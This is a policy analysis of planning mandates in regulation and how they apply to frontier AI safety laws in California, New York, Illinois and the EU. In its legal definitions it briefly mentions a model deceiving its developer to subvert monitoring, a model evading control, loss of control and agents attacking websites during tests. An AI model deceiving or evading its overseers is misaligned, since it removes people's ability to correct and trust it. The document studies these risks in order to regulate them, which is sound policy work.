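# What evidence on mandated planning implies for frontier AI safety and security laws

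## What planning mandates are and when theory favours them

Management-based regulation works through firms' own planning and management. Its main form is the planning mandate, a law that requires a firm to study a risk it creates, write a plan to reduce it and, in most versions, carry the plan out. The firm chooses the measures. US agencies have used planning mandates since the 1990s against food contamination and chemical accidents, and Massachusetts has used one to cut the use of toxic chemicals in manufacturing. More recently, California, New York and Illinois have taken the same approach to developers of the most capable AI models, and the European Union has done so through a code of practice. The theory of when planning mandates should work predates these AI rules, and the people who developed it had meat plants and chemical works in mind.

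### Planning, acting and output

Suppose a government wants a chemical plant to emit less of a toxic gas. It could order the plant to install a scrubber, a device that washes pollutants out of exhaust gas. This is prescriptive regulation, which specifies the technology or practice a firm must use. The government could instead cap the amount of gas the plant may emit. This is performance-based regulation, which sets a result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. Or the government could impose a planning mandate, which would require the plant's managers to trace where the gas comes from, look for ways to reduce it and write a plan.

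*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), still the standard theoretical treatment, sorts these rules by the stage of a firm's activity they target. A firm plans, then acts, and its actions produce both goods it can sell and harms to others, such as pollution and accidents. The scrubber order applies to the plant's actions, and the emission cap applies to its outputs. A planning mandate applies before either, in the hope that better planning will change what the plant does and so what it emits. All three rules have the same final aim, but the planning mandate pursues it least directly.

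People often confuse planning mandates with performance rules, since both leave the choice of measures to the firm. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) notes that management rules are sometimes mislabelled "performance-based". A plant that writes a careful plan but emits as much gas as before may have complied fully with a planning mandate, even though it has broken an emission cap.

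Disclosure laws do not fit neatly into this scheme. If a law makes the plant publish its emissions so that neighbours can know about them, Coglianese and Lazer treat disclosure as the law's goal, not as a separate kind of rule. If the purpose is to make managers notice and act on their own emissions, they count the law as an elementary form of management-based regulation, because gathering information is the first step in planning.

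*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a committee report from the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, uses a slightly different scheme with four types. It adds the general duty, under which the law requires a plant to avoid a dangerous release, without specifying how, and penalises the plant if one happens. A planning mandate resembles a general duty in that both direct managers to the whole problem rather than to one cause of it. But a planning mandate still requires particular actions, the analysis and the plan, which an inspector can check for before anything goes wrong.

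### The framework of 2003

Coglianese and Lazer start from the fact that governments have to pay for research, monitoring and enforcement. If a government could learn everything and enforce anything for free, any type of rule could work. It could write a perfect technology rule for every plant, tax each unit of harm at exactly its cost to society, or judge every plan instantly. A firm can usually find out more cheaply than the government how to reduce the harm it does, but it has little reason to spend money finding out or to tell the government what it knows. The problem is how to make use of the firm's cheaper knowledge, and in their account the answer depends mainly on two features of the situation.

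One factor is how cheaply the government can measure the harmful output. A performance rule is workable where measurement is cheap, whether it is direct or uses a good proxy. For instance, regulators can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs, without a detector in the stack.

The other factor is how alike the firms are, meaning whether most of them run similar operations at a given time and whether their technology stays fairly stable over the years. If every chemical plant used the same process, a regulator could study it once and order the same scrubber everywhere. If the plants differ, the same order will waste money at some and do nothing at others. If processes keep changing, the order goes out of date, and it also removes the plants' reason to look for something better than a scrubber.

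Putting the two features together gives the following table.

| | Firms are alike and technology is stable | Firms differ or technology keeps changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is cheap to measure** | Prescriptive and performance-based rules both workable; performance-based usually cheaper | Performance-based rules |
| **Output is hard to measure** | Prescriptive rules | Planning mandates |

A problem can fall in the bottom right-hand cell if the government is worried about an explosion at the plant rather than emissions from its stack. Explosions are rare, and no laboratory test shows how close a plant is to having one. Deaths are easy to count, but the rule exists to prevent them. Coglianese adds in *Reducing Risk with Management-Based Regulation* that such catastrophes often arise from interactions between components rather than the failure of a single part that a rule could target. Even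 firms with similar technology put it together in different ways. The process safety rule that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted in 1992 covered more than 25,000 facilities, from pharmaceutical factories to public wastewater works, and it is hard to imagine a list of equipment that would suit them all.

This argument is mostly by elimination. The table identifies problems on which the other two types of rule do badly, but it does not show that a planning mandate does well on them. Coglianese and Lazer present the two features as necessary conditions and call the benefits of planning mandates in this cell "just potential", because firms may still write plans that serve only themselves, or write good plans and ignore them. The argument also does not rule out planning mandates in other cells, since the same article allows that compulsory good management could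 sometimes beat the available technology even in an industry of similar firms.

The table also applies to individual problems, and one industry usually has several. The National Academies give the example of oil and gas pipelines. Steel pipe corrodes from the outside, engineers understand why, and a low-voltage current prevents it almost anywhere, so US and Canadian regulators require the current. Pipes can also split under too much pressure, so the US regulator sets a formula for the maximum safe pressure and lets the designer choose the steel and the wall thickness. And people hit pipes with diggers and ploughs, at rates that depend on who lives and works nearby. The US regulator therefore requires a notification system for anyone about to dig, plus a written damage prevention programme that each operator fits to its own route. In practice, planning mandates tend to be added to more specific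 rules to catch what those rules miss.

### What else has to hold

Besides the two features in the table, the case for a planning mandate requires that the firm know more than the regulator, that its interests align at least partly with the public's, and that the regulator be able to tell a good plan from a bad one.

Planning mandates are attractive mainly because they draw on what firms know. Coglianese and Starobin (2020), in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe them as a way to get firms to use that knowledge to look for cheaper or better measures than a uniform rule would impose. Managers know which machines are unreliable and which shifts are short of staff, and they learn of changes in the plant long before an inspector does. But the same knowledge lets a firm conceal hazards. The firm's expertise is most useful for hazards that an inspector would never spot, but as Coglianese and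 Lazer point out, a firm may see little benefit in writing these down, especially if they are expensive to fix.

On the firm's interests, Coglianese and Lazer offer a small model. Let C be the cost of making a plan and M the net gain or loss to the firm from carrying it out. Before it plans, the firm knows C but has only an expectation of M, written E(M). Left to itself, it will plan if E(M) is greater than C, and once it has a plan it will carry it out if M is greater than zero. That gives four cases:

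- **E(M) > C and M > 0.** The firm plans and acts without any law. Voluntary environmental management schemes rest on this hope.
- **E(M) < C and M > 0.** The firm would not bother to look, but it would act on what it found. The law need only require planning.
- **E(M) > C and M < 0.** The firm plans in the hope of savings and then finds that the measures cost more than they return. The law has to make it act.
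- **E(M) < C and M < 0.** The firm will neither plan nor act unless the law requires both.

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act requires large users of toxic chemicals to look for ways to use less, but not to adopt any. It rests on the assumption that firms expect to gain less from planning than it costs (E(M) < C), but that planning will turn up measures worth adopting (M > 0). Once a firm has paid for the planning, it will adopt any measure that pays for itself from then on. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is probably one in which the law must require both planning and action. Their example is food safety. A food company does not want to poison its customers, but an illness is hard to trace back to one processing plant, so the company's own incentive is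 too weak.

A duty to act can also discourage planning, as the article shows with a numerical example. Suppose the chemical plant sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a change worth $1 million to it, and otherwise expects nothing. E(M) is then $100,000, and the plant will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator will force the plant to adopt it at a cost of $2 million, E(M) falls to minus $100,000 and the plant would rather not plan. A law that makes firms carry out their plans therefore also needs to require planning, and to make it visible enough that firms cannot hide what they find.

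How much the regulator needs to understand depends on which of these cases it faces. Where firms will gladly act on what they find, it may be enough to check that they made an effort, for instance by hiring trained people and studying the causes of the hazard. Where firms' interests diverge from the public's, the regulator has to judge the plan itself, because otherwise firms will write whichever plan costs them least. This is hard to do, and the early US experience with food safety plans was discouraging, even though the US Department of Agriculture had inspectors permanently stationed in every meat and poultry plant under its authority. Under HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points), a processor finds the points in its production at which it can control contamination, sets a limit for each and monitors them. According to the audit that Coglianese and Lazer cite, the inspectors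 could judge whether a plant was following its plan but not whether the plan was any good. When the department examined 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44 of them, and in 42 the reason was an incomplete hazard analysis. The sample was less than 1% of all plants, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

Coglianese and Lazer concede that the conditions that stop a government from writing good standards may also make it harder to define good management. The regulator may therefore be least able to recognise a good plan where the case for planning mandates over other rules is strongest.

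The National Academies add that firms need the capacity to plan, a condition the 2003 framework leaves mostly in the background. Large offshore oil companies generally prefer planning mandates. When the US pipeline regulator extended one to local gas distribution, many small utilities complained that they lacked the engineers for it and would rather have had precise instructions. The regulator ended up helping to develop software that the utilities could use to write their plans. Regulators also differ in capacity. The US offshore agency had about 125 inspectors, most of them used to working through checklists, for more than 2,000 facilities, so it made operators hire independent auditors. The British and Norwegian agencies employ relatively large specialist staffs for fewer than 500 facilities.

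### Design choices

Planning mandates can differ greatly from one another. Coglianese and Lazer discuss what the plan must contain, whether the firm must carry it out, who approves it and who monitors the firm afterwards. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, add how much of the firm's information outsiders can see. The table gives a lighter and a heavier version of each choice.

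| Choice | Lighter version | Heavier version |
|---|---|---|
| What must the plan contain? | A good-faith evaluation of options (Massachusetts) | Written procedures for start-up, shutdown, emergencies and other listed situations (US chemical accident rule) |
| Must the firm carry it out? | No (Massachusetts) | Yes (HACCP, US chemical accident rules) |
| Who sees it? | The plan stays confidential and the public cannot read it (Massachusetts) | Inspectors can read the plan and essentially all related records (HACCP for meat) |
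| Who approves it? | Nobody in advance; inspectors look at it later (US fish processing) | The regulator, before the firm may use it (Canadian fish processing) |
| Who checks afterwards? | An inspector about once a year (US fish processing) | Inspectors continuously on site (US meat processing) |

If the law is vague about what a plan must contain, an inspector cannot enforce it without being arbitrary, and a friendly inspector can read it in the firm's favour. A very detailed law becomes prescriptive regulation and loses the flexibility that justified a planning mandate. Some agencies try to avoid both problems by keeping the binding rule general and putting the detail in guidance that firms are free to ignore. Others add a few hard limits, as the Department of Agriculture does by combining HACCP with tests for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*.

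Confidentiality protects trade secrets but removes any pressure that neighbours and customers might have applied. If inspectors can see the records, a firm that expects a penalty for what it writes down has a reason to write down less or to falsify it. One critic of HACCP cited by Coglianese and Lazer thought that without whistleblower protection, firms had little reason to keep honest records.

Approval in advance makes most sense where nobody can say beforehand what an acceptable plan looks like, or where firms are likely to treat planning as mere paperwork. It also lets the regulator pass on what it has learned from other firms. The main argument against it is cost, because the regulator still has to inspect afterwards, which becomes prohibitive when there are many sites. Coglianese and Lazer think this explains why the US Food and Drug Administration, which was short of money, reviewed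 fish processors' plans only after the fact, while its better-funded Canadian counterpart could require approval first.

A government can hand part of this work to private reviewers. Massachusetts requires a state-authorised planner to certify each plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency has experimented with outside auditors for its chemical accident rule. Private reviewers may know a type of plant better than a civil servant who visits all kinds, and they help a small agency's budget go further. But a reviewer whom the firm chooses and pays has some reason to be lenient, so the regulator must watch both.

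## What the frontier AI laws require

California, New York and Illinois each require the largest AI developers to write a plan for preventing catastrophes, publish it and follow it. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a single regulatory template behind all three statutes, and many of their paragraphs match almost word for word. The European Union's binding AI Act sets broad duties for providers of the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI describes one way to meet them. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers severe risks.

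### Which developers and which risks

The state laws cover anyone who trains a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Most of the planning duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only a few companies meet both tests. The AI Act has no revenue test, and it presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Even so, the European Commission says the number of providers concerned is small.

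All three states define catastrophic risk in nearly identical terms. In the Californian version, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

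- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the text of the EU chapter, covers similar risks and adds large-scale manipulation of people.

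| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Filing from January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| **Coverage** | Over 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties above $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
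| **Framework contents** | Ten topics, including capability thresholds, mitigations, security and internal use | Same ten, "in detail" | Same ten | Code: how the provider identifies, analyses, accepts and mitigates risks |
| **Duty to follow it** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signatories commit to implementing it |
| **Publication and redaction** | Framework online; redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal compliance | Same | Same, plus redacted audit report | Code: framework goes to the AI Office; public summaries as necessary |
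| **Incident deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent danger | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Outside audit** | None required | None required | Every year | No compliance audit; code calls for outside model evaluation, with exceptions |
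| **Enforcer** | Attorney General | Attorney General; financial services department for filings | Attorney General; emergency management agency for filings | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

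### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025. SB 53 lists ten topics that a large developer's safety framework must address. The most important is probably the capability thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The framework must also describe the mitigations the developer applies based on its assessments, and how it reviews them before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must cover the risks of that internal use, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the response to critical safety incidents. The remaining topics are outside assessment, national and international standards, internal governance and updates to the framework.

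The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic. For example, it must explain its approach to using outside assessors, but the list doesn't require it to hire any. It must review the framework every year. It can rewrite the framework without approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

Each time a frontier developer, large or small, releases a model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential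 summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. In New York and Illinois, the agency must agree to any schedule other than every three months.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury, so a developer would not have to report stolen weights that the thief had not yet used. Where no harm has yet occurred, the only reportable event is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show materially increased catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines do not make any more events reportable.

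A developer that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redactions, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The statute does not give the state a general right to read the unredacted framework. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents each year.

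SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General any concerns about catastrophic danger or violations of the law, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates on any investigation. These protections partly address a critic's objection about whistleblowers under HACCP. Illinois has similar provisions, but the amended RAISE Act has none.

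Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty. The penalty applies to missing or deficient documents, unreported incidents, false statements and failure to follow the framework. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, as do the equivalent clauses in New York and Illinois. A smaller frontier developer must still publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it faces no fine under these clauses if it doesn't.

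### What New York first passed, and what it kept

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), required a large developer to implement a "safety and security protocol" before deploying a frontier model. It defined large developers by their spending on computing for frontier models (more than $100 million) rather than by revenue.

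The protocol was a written plan, like California's framework, but it had to meet a standard of quality. It had to describe "reasonable protections and procedures" that, if successfully implemented, would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm". It also had to describe reasonable cybersecurity protections, set out a detailed procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, and name senior staff responsible for compliance. A plan made up of useless measures would not have met this definition, even if the developer followed it faithfully.

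Two further duties did not depend on the plan. A large developer had to put appropriate safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it could not deploy a model if doing so would create such a risk. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. The deployment ban was a loose form of performance-based regulation. A developer that had deployed a model with a reasonable level of risk would not have broken the ban, even if the model later caused a disaster, so Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) seems wrong to list it under "strict liability".

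The original act also gave officials more information and enforcement power. They could ask to see the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Developers had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction, or for a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one.

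Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers agree to change it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law firm Wiley reports in a client alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, that the legislature had the amendment by 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March. Hochul signed it on 27 March. The amended act, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with one that follows SB 53 closely.

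The new article drops the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models and the duty to put appropriate safeguards in place. It does not forbid a developer to deploy a model because of the danger the model poses. It does have a registration requirement, under which a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a statement of its owners and contacts and paid its share of the programme's costs. Failing to file carries a penalty of $1,000 a day.

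The "safety and security protocol" became a "frontier AI framework", which the act defines as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. The definition no longer requires the measures to be reasonable or to reduce the risk if carried out. The maximum penalties fell by 90%, and the violations section no longer mentions injunctions. The list of reportable incidents also shrank. The original had included the theft or escape of model weights and the critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

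New York's version is still somewhat stricter than California's. The developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten topics, which should make vague answers harder to defend. The 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. A new office in the Department of Financial Services administers the act and can make rules to implement it. These rules may require developers to report and publish more and to submit their frameworks to the office, so the state could learn more from developers without a new statute. It is less clear that the rules could set how safe a model has to be, since the additions listed in the act all concern information.

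### What Illinois adds

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, combines California's ten topics with New York's 72-hour deadline, registration requirement and penalties. The main addition is that developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Illinois was the first state to require this.

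Illinois's framework duty starts two years after California's, so it may change little for a company that already complies with SB 53. The audit requirement is new, and a developer that skips the audit faces the same penalties as one that breaks its own framework. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in large developers' transparency reports to be machine-readable.

### The EU code, with and without a signature

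Article 55 of the AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties are broad, and a provider could reasonably be unsure how much testing or security would satisfy them.

The code's safety chapter turns them into ten commitments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* sets out. A signatory adopts a "state-of-the-art" framework, identifies the systemic risks that stem from its model, analyses each one and determines whether the risks are acceptable under criteria it specifies itself. It commits to using that determination to decide whether to proceed with development, release or use. Before placing the model on the market, it sends a report on its assessment and mitigations to the AI Office, the part of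 the Commission that supervises these models. The three states, by contrast, rely mainly on what developers publish.

The code, by Samwald and colleagues, sets deadlines for reporting incidents according to the type of harm. Providers have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms. Theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if no one is injured. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test models, but a signatory may skip this if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

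Providers don't have to sign the Code of Practice. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may show compliance by other appropriate methods. Article 55 imposes the same duties on providers whether or not they sign. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to request information from any of them, demand access to a model or order a recall, and the maximum fine is the same. For a company with worldwide turnover of $20 billion, that maximum would be 3%, or $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

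A signatory can rely on the code's measures to show that it complies with the Act, although following them is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission could not fine a signatory for breaking a commitment unless it also found a breach of the Act. A provider that has not signed must show that its own methods are adequate. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a provider compare its measures with the code's and explain the gaps, and warns that the provider may receive more requests for information. The code is therefore likely to serve as a benchmark even for providers that rejected it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

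### Planning, disclosure and outside standards

The duties to write a framework, assess risks and review the framework each year are planning duties. Coglianese and Lazer discuss design choices about implementation, approval and contents. The three state laws take the more demanding option on implementation, because they require the firm to carry out its plan. They take the less demanding option on approval, because no official has to accept the framework before the developer can use it. The EU code does not require prior approval either, though signatories submit their frameworks and reports. The state laws fall in between on contents, because they specify the topics but not what the developer must conclude about them.

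The transparency reports, incident reports, internal-use summaries and ownership filings are disclosure duties, with some information going to the public and some only to the state. Publishing the framework is also a form of disclosure, and SB 53's findings emphasize disclosure more than planning. In them, the legislature notes that the major developers already had frameworks but that their reporting was not always consistent or sufficient, and it states its intent to create more transparency. Under Coglianese and Lazer's test of purpose, SB 53 looks like a disclosure law on those findings alone. Its penalty for departing from the framework is evidence against that classification, although the penalty also gives readers more reason to believe what is in the framework.

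For a few duties, the law sets the standard instead of leaving it to the developer. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. They may not retaliate against protected whistleblowers in California or Illinois. They have to meet reporting deadlines, and in Illinois they and their auditors may not have a financial interest in each other. All of these rules govern information and the people who handle it, and none limits how dangerous a model may be.

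The state laws therefore set no acceptable level of risk. The figures of fifty casualties and $1 billion in damage set how severe an outcome must be for the laws to cover it, but not how likely it may be. The capability thresholds are those "used by the large frontier developer". Suppose one developer will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe from a new model and another will accept only 1 in a million. Both could comply if each wrote an otherwise adequate framework, published it and followed it. A developer must describe how it reviews whether its mitigations are adequate before deployment, but the laws do not define "adequate". A developer that finds its mitigations inadequate may still deploy under these laws unless its own framework forbids it.

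Existing law may still impose a standard. All three statutes preserve duties under it, so someone harmed by a model could argue in court that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A signatory in the EU also chooses its own acceptance criteria, but the Commission can in principle decide that the signatory has not mitigated a risk as Article 55 requires. None of the state statutes gives its Attorney General a comparable power over a framework that is complete, honestly described and followed.

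### Federal pre-emption

Under the US Constitution, a federal statute can override state law on the same subject. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government.

Congress had not passed a comparable frontier AI law when Illinois acted in July 2026. Capitol News Illinois reported that Pritzker complained at the signing that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation. In December 2025, President Trump had issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would need to persuade a judge that existing federal law or the Constitution bars the statute.

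The state laws also let some federal rules substitute for state requirements without pre-empting them. California and New York allow their agencies to designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as their own. A developer that meets it is treated as meeting the state's reporting duty, though in New York it must still send the state copies of its reports. Illinois goes further and lets a developer satisfy any part of the act by complying with a designated federal standard, to the extent that it meets that standard. But the federal standard must require independent audits substantially equivalent to the state's own, so a federal law modelled on SB 53 would not qualify.

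## Four views of planning laws for frontier AI

The American state laws let each developer decide how much risk to accept, and people disagree about whether they should. Some scholars think AI is too varied and changes too fast for a government to do much better. Advisers to California's governor would keep developers' plans but add state standards and outside checks. A coalition of advocacy groups wants the government to set the risk limits itself. Others worry about useless paperwork and would keep the law narrow or rely on industry promises. The positions overlap a good deal, and all four include at least some outside review of what developers do.

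### AI is too varied for fixed rules

Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), extend the 2003 framework to AI. They use "guardrail" to mean any fixed rule, whether prescriptive or performance-based.

They begin by arguing that AI models vary widely. One looks for skin cancer, another recommends films and a third writes code, and differences in how engineers build and train a model can greatly change how it behaves. They cite harms as varied as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian in Arizona, social media algorithms showing suicide content to a girl who later killed herself, and an experimental Amazon hiring tool favouring men. The technology also keeps changing, as developers reconfigure models and train them on new data.

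This puts AI in the cell of the 2003 table where planning mandates are the only option left. A regulator would not know which design to prescribe, and the harmful outputs would often be too numerous, too hard to define or practically impossible to monitor from outside.

They also think fixed rules can backfire. For example, a law might ban developers from using race as a variable. A model may still learn to discriminate by race using postcodes, which correlate with race, and the ban could stop the developer from detecting this.

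They propose a planning mandate instead, which they compare to a leash. A leash gives a dog room to explore, but it protects children only while someone holds the other end. A mandate might require AI developers to practice red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

Coglianese and Crum concede that firms may produce plans merely as a formality, so they want regulators or third parties to audit the plans. They allow specific rules where the right response is obvious, such as requiring a chatbot to point users to a crisis hotline if they ask how to harm themselves. They also favor stricter oversight where a system has already behaved badly, which may mean requiring the regulator's approval of the firm's plan. None of the three state laws requires approval. This year AI agents attacked business and government websites while developers were testing their hacking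 ability, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Coglianese and Crum wrote before these attacks, but their reasoning seems to justify more than the state laws now require.

Their argument is also about AI in general, whereas the frontier laws cover a few companies and a short list of catastrophes. A regulator can set a rule about help with biological weapons without foreseeing every use of a model, so much of the argument from variety doesn't apply to these laws. More of the argument from change applies, because people keep finding new ways to get dangerous help out of a model, and a test that was adequate last year may not be now.

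### Plans need state standards and outside checks

A milder defence of SB 53 is that it will help governments find out what a better law would require. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that legislators may lock in bad policy if they act early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. They see SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma, because the evidence that developers disclose under it can inform later laws. They think further measures should follow, including better evaluation of models, fuller incident reporting and a response to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design more capable AI without human input.

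California's government has since gone further. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, some of which had been in the bill he vetoed two years earlier, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. In response, the Government Operations Agency wrote *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Its main recommendation, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), is that the state set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

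The case for combining state standards with independent testing rests on two problems. A developer can set itself a weak standard and follow it perfectly, and a reader of the published plan cannot tell whether the developer follows it or whether the measures work. State standards would address the first problem and independent testing the second. Either one alone would leave a gap, because without a state standard an auditor can only confirm that the developer did what it said it would do.

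The advisers also doubt that developers deserve trust. In Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, accuses large technology companies of a "cavalier attitude toward risk". Rob Reich of Stanford University complains that a developer's staff cafeteria gets more oversight than its models.

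The report recommends letting officials order a model shut down in an emergency. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The report also recommends letting officials cap recursive self-improvement. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, incident reports would be due in 48 hours instead of 15 days.

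These proposals still include planning. The report builds on SB 53, and developers would have to write new protocols for containing and shutting down their own models. Licensed reviewers, rather than the legislature, would turn the state's standards into tests, which makes some allowance for the speed of change. This does not fully answer Coglianese and Crum's objection, since someone still has to know what a dangerous model looks like. The authors address only catastrophic risk, not discrimination or job loss, and they acknowledge that auditors who depend on developers for work may be lenient with them.

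Legislators would have to pass all of this. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority, but how soon he would take up the baseline standards is less clear. Anthropic has welcomed the report's contribution to the debate on independent evaluation. Its spokesman on the matter, Tino Cuéllar, co-wrote *Trust but Verify* before joining the company.

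### The government should set the limits

Competition is probably the best argument for requiring more than plans. Suppose two developers have each promised not to release a model above a certain level of capability until they have added safeguards. The first reaches that level and finds that the safeguards will take six months. If its rival is about to release, the first developer will lose customers and perhaps its lead by waiting. It then has a strong reason to decide that its existing safeguards are adequate, or to raise the threshold. SB 53 allows it to raise the threshold if it publishes its reasons.

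In the terms of Coglianese and Lazer's model, competition lowers M, the firm's gain from carrying out its plan, just when the plan begins to matter. Both developers might prefer that both wait, but neither can make the other wait by writing its own plan. Better information or more sincere managers would not change this, but a limit on both developers would, whether it was a ban, a licence or liability for the harm.

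Some evidence suggests that developers see the problem this way. Jefferson Public Radio reports that several industry leaders endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development. If slowing down alone did a company little harm, it would have less need to persuade its rivals. But a leading company might also favour a general slowdown to preserve its lead, so the endorsements are weak evidence.

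The groups that campaign for binding limits tend to base their case on trust instead. In a letter to US Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, the Future of Life Institute and Public Citizen, ask that government, not AI companies, set enforceable safety standards. They write that companies have released products that endanger users and have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that outsiders cannot tell whether companies keep their own commitments. These are good reasons for independent verification but weaker ones for government limits, because a verified plan might solve the problem of trust, though it would not stop the race.

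*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is more specific. It proposes that US agencies and national laboratories sort AI models into hazard levels and require safeguards for each. The precedents are the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers with full access to their models and facilities. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks in AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions could face civil liability.

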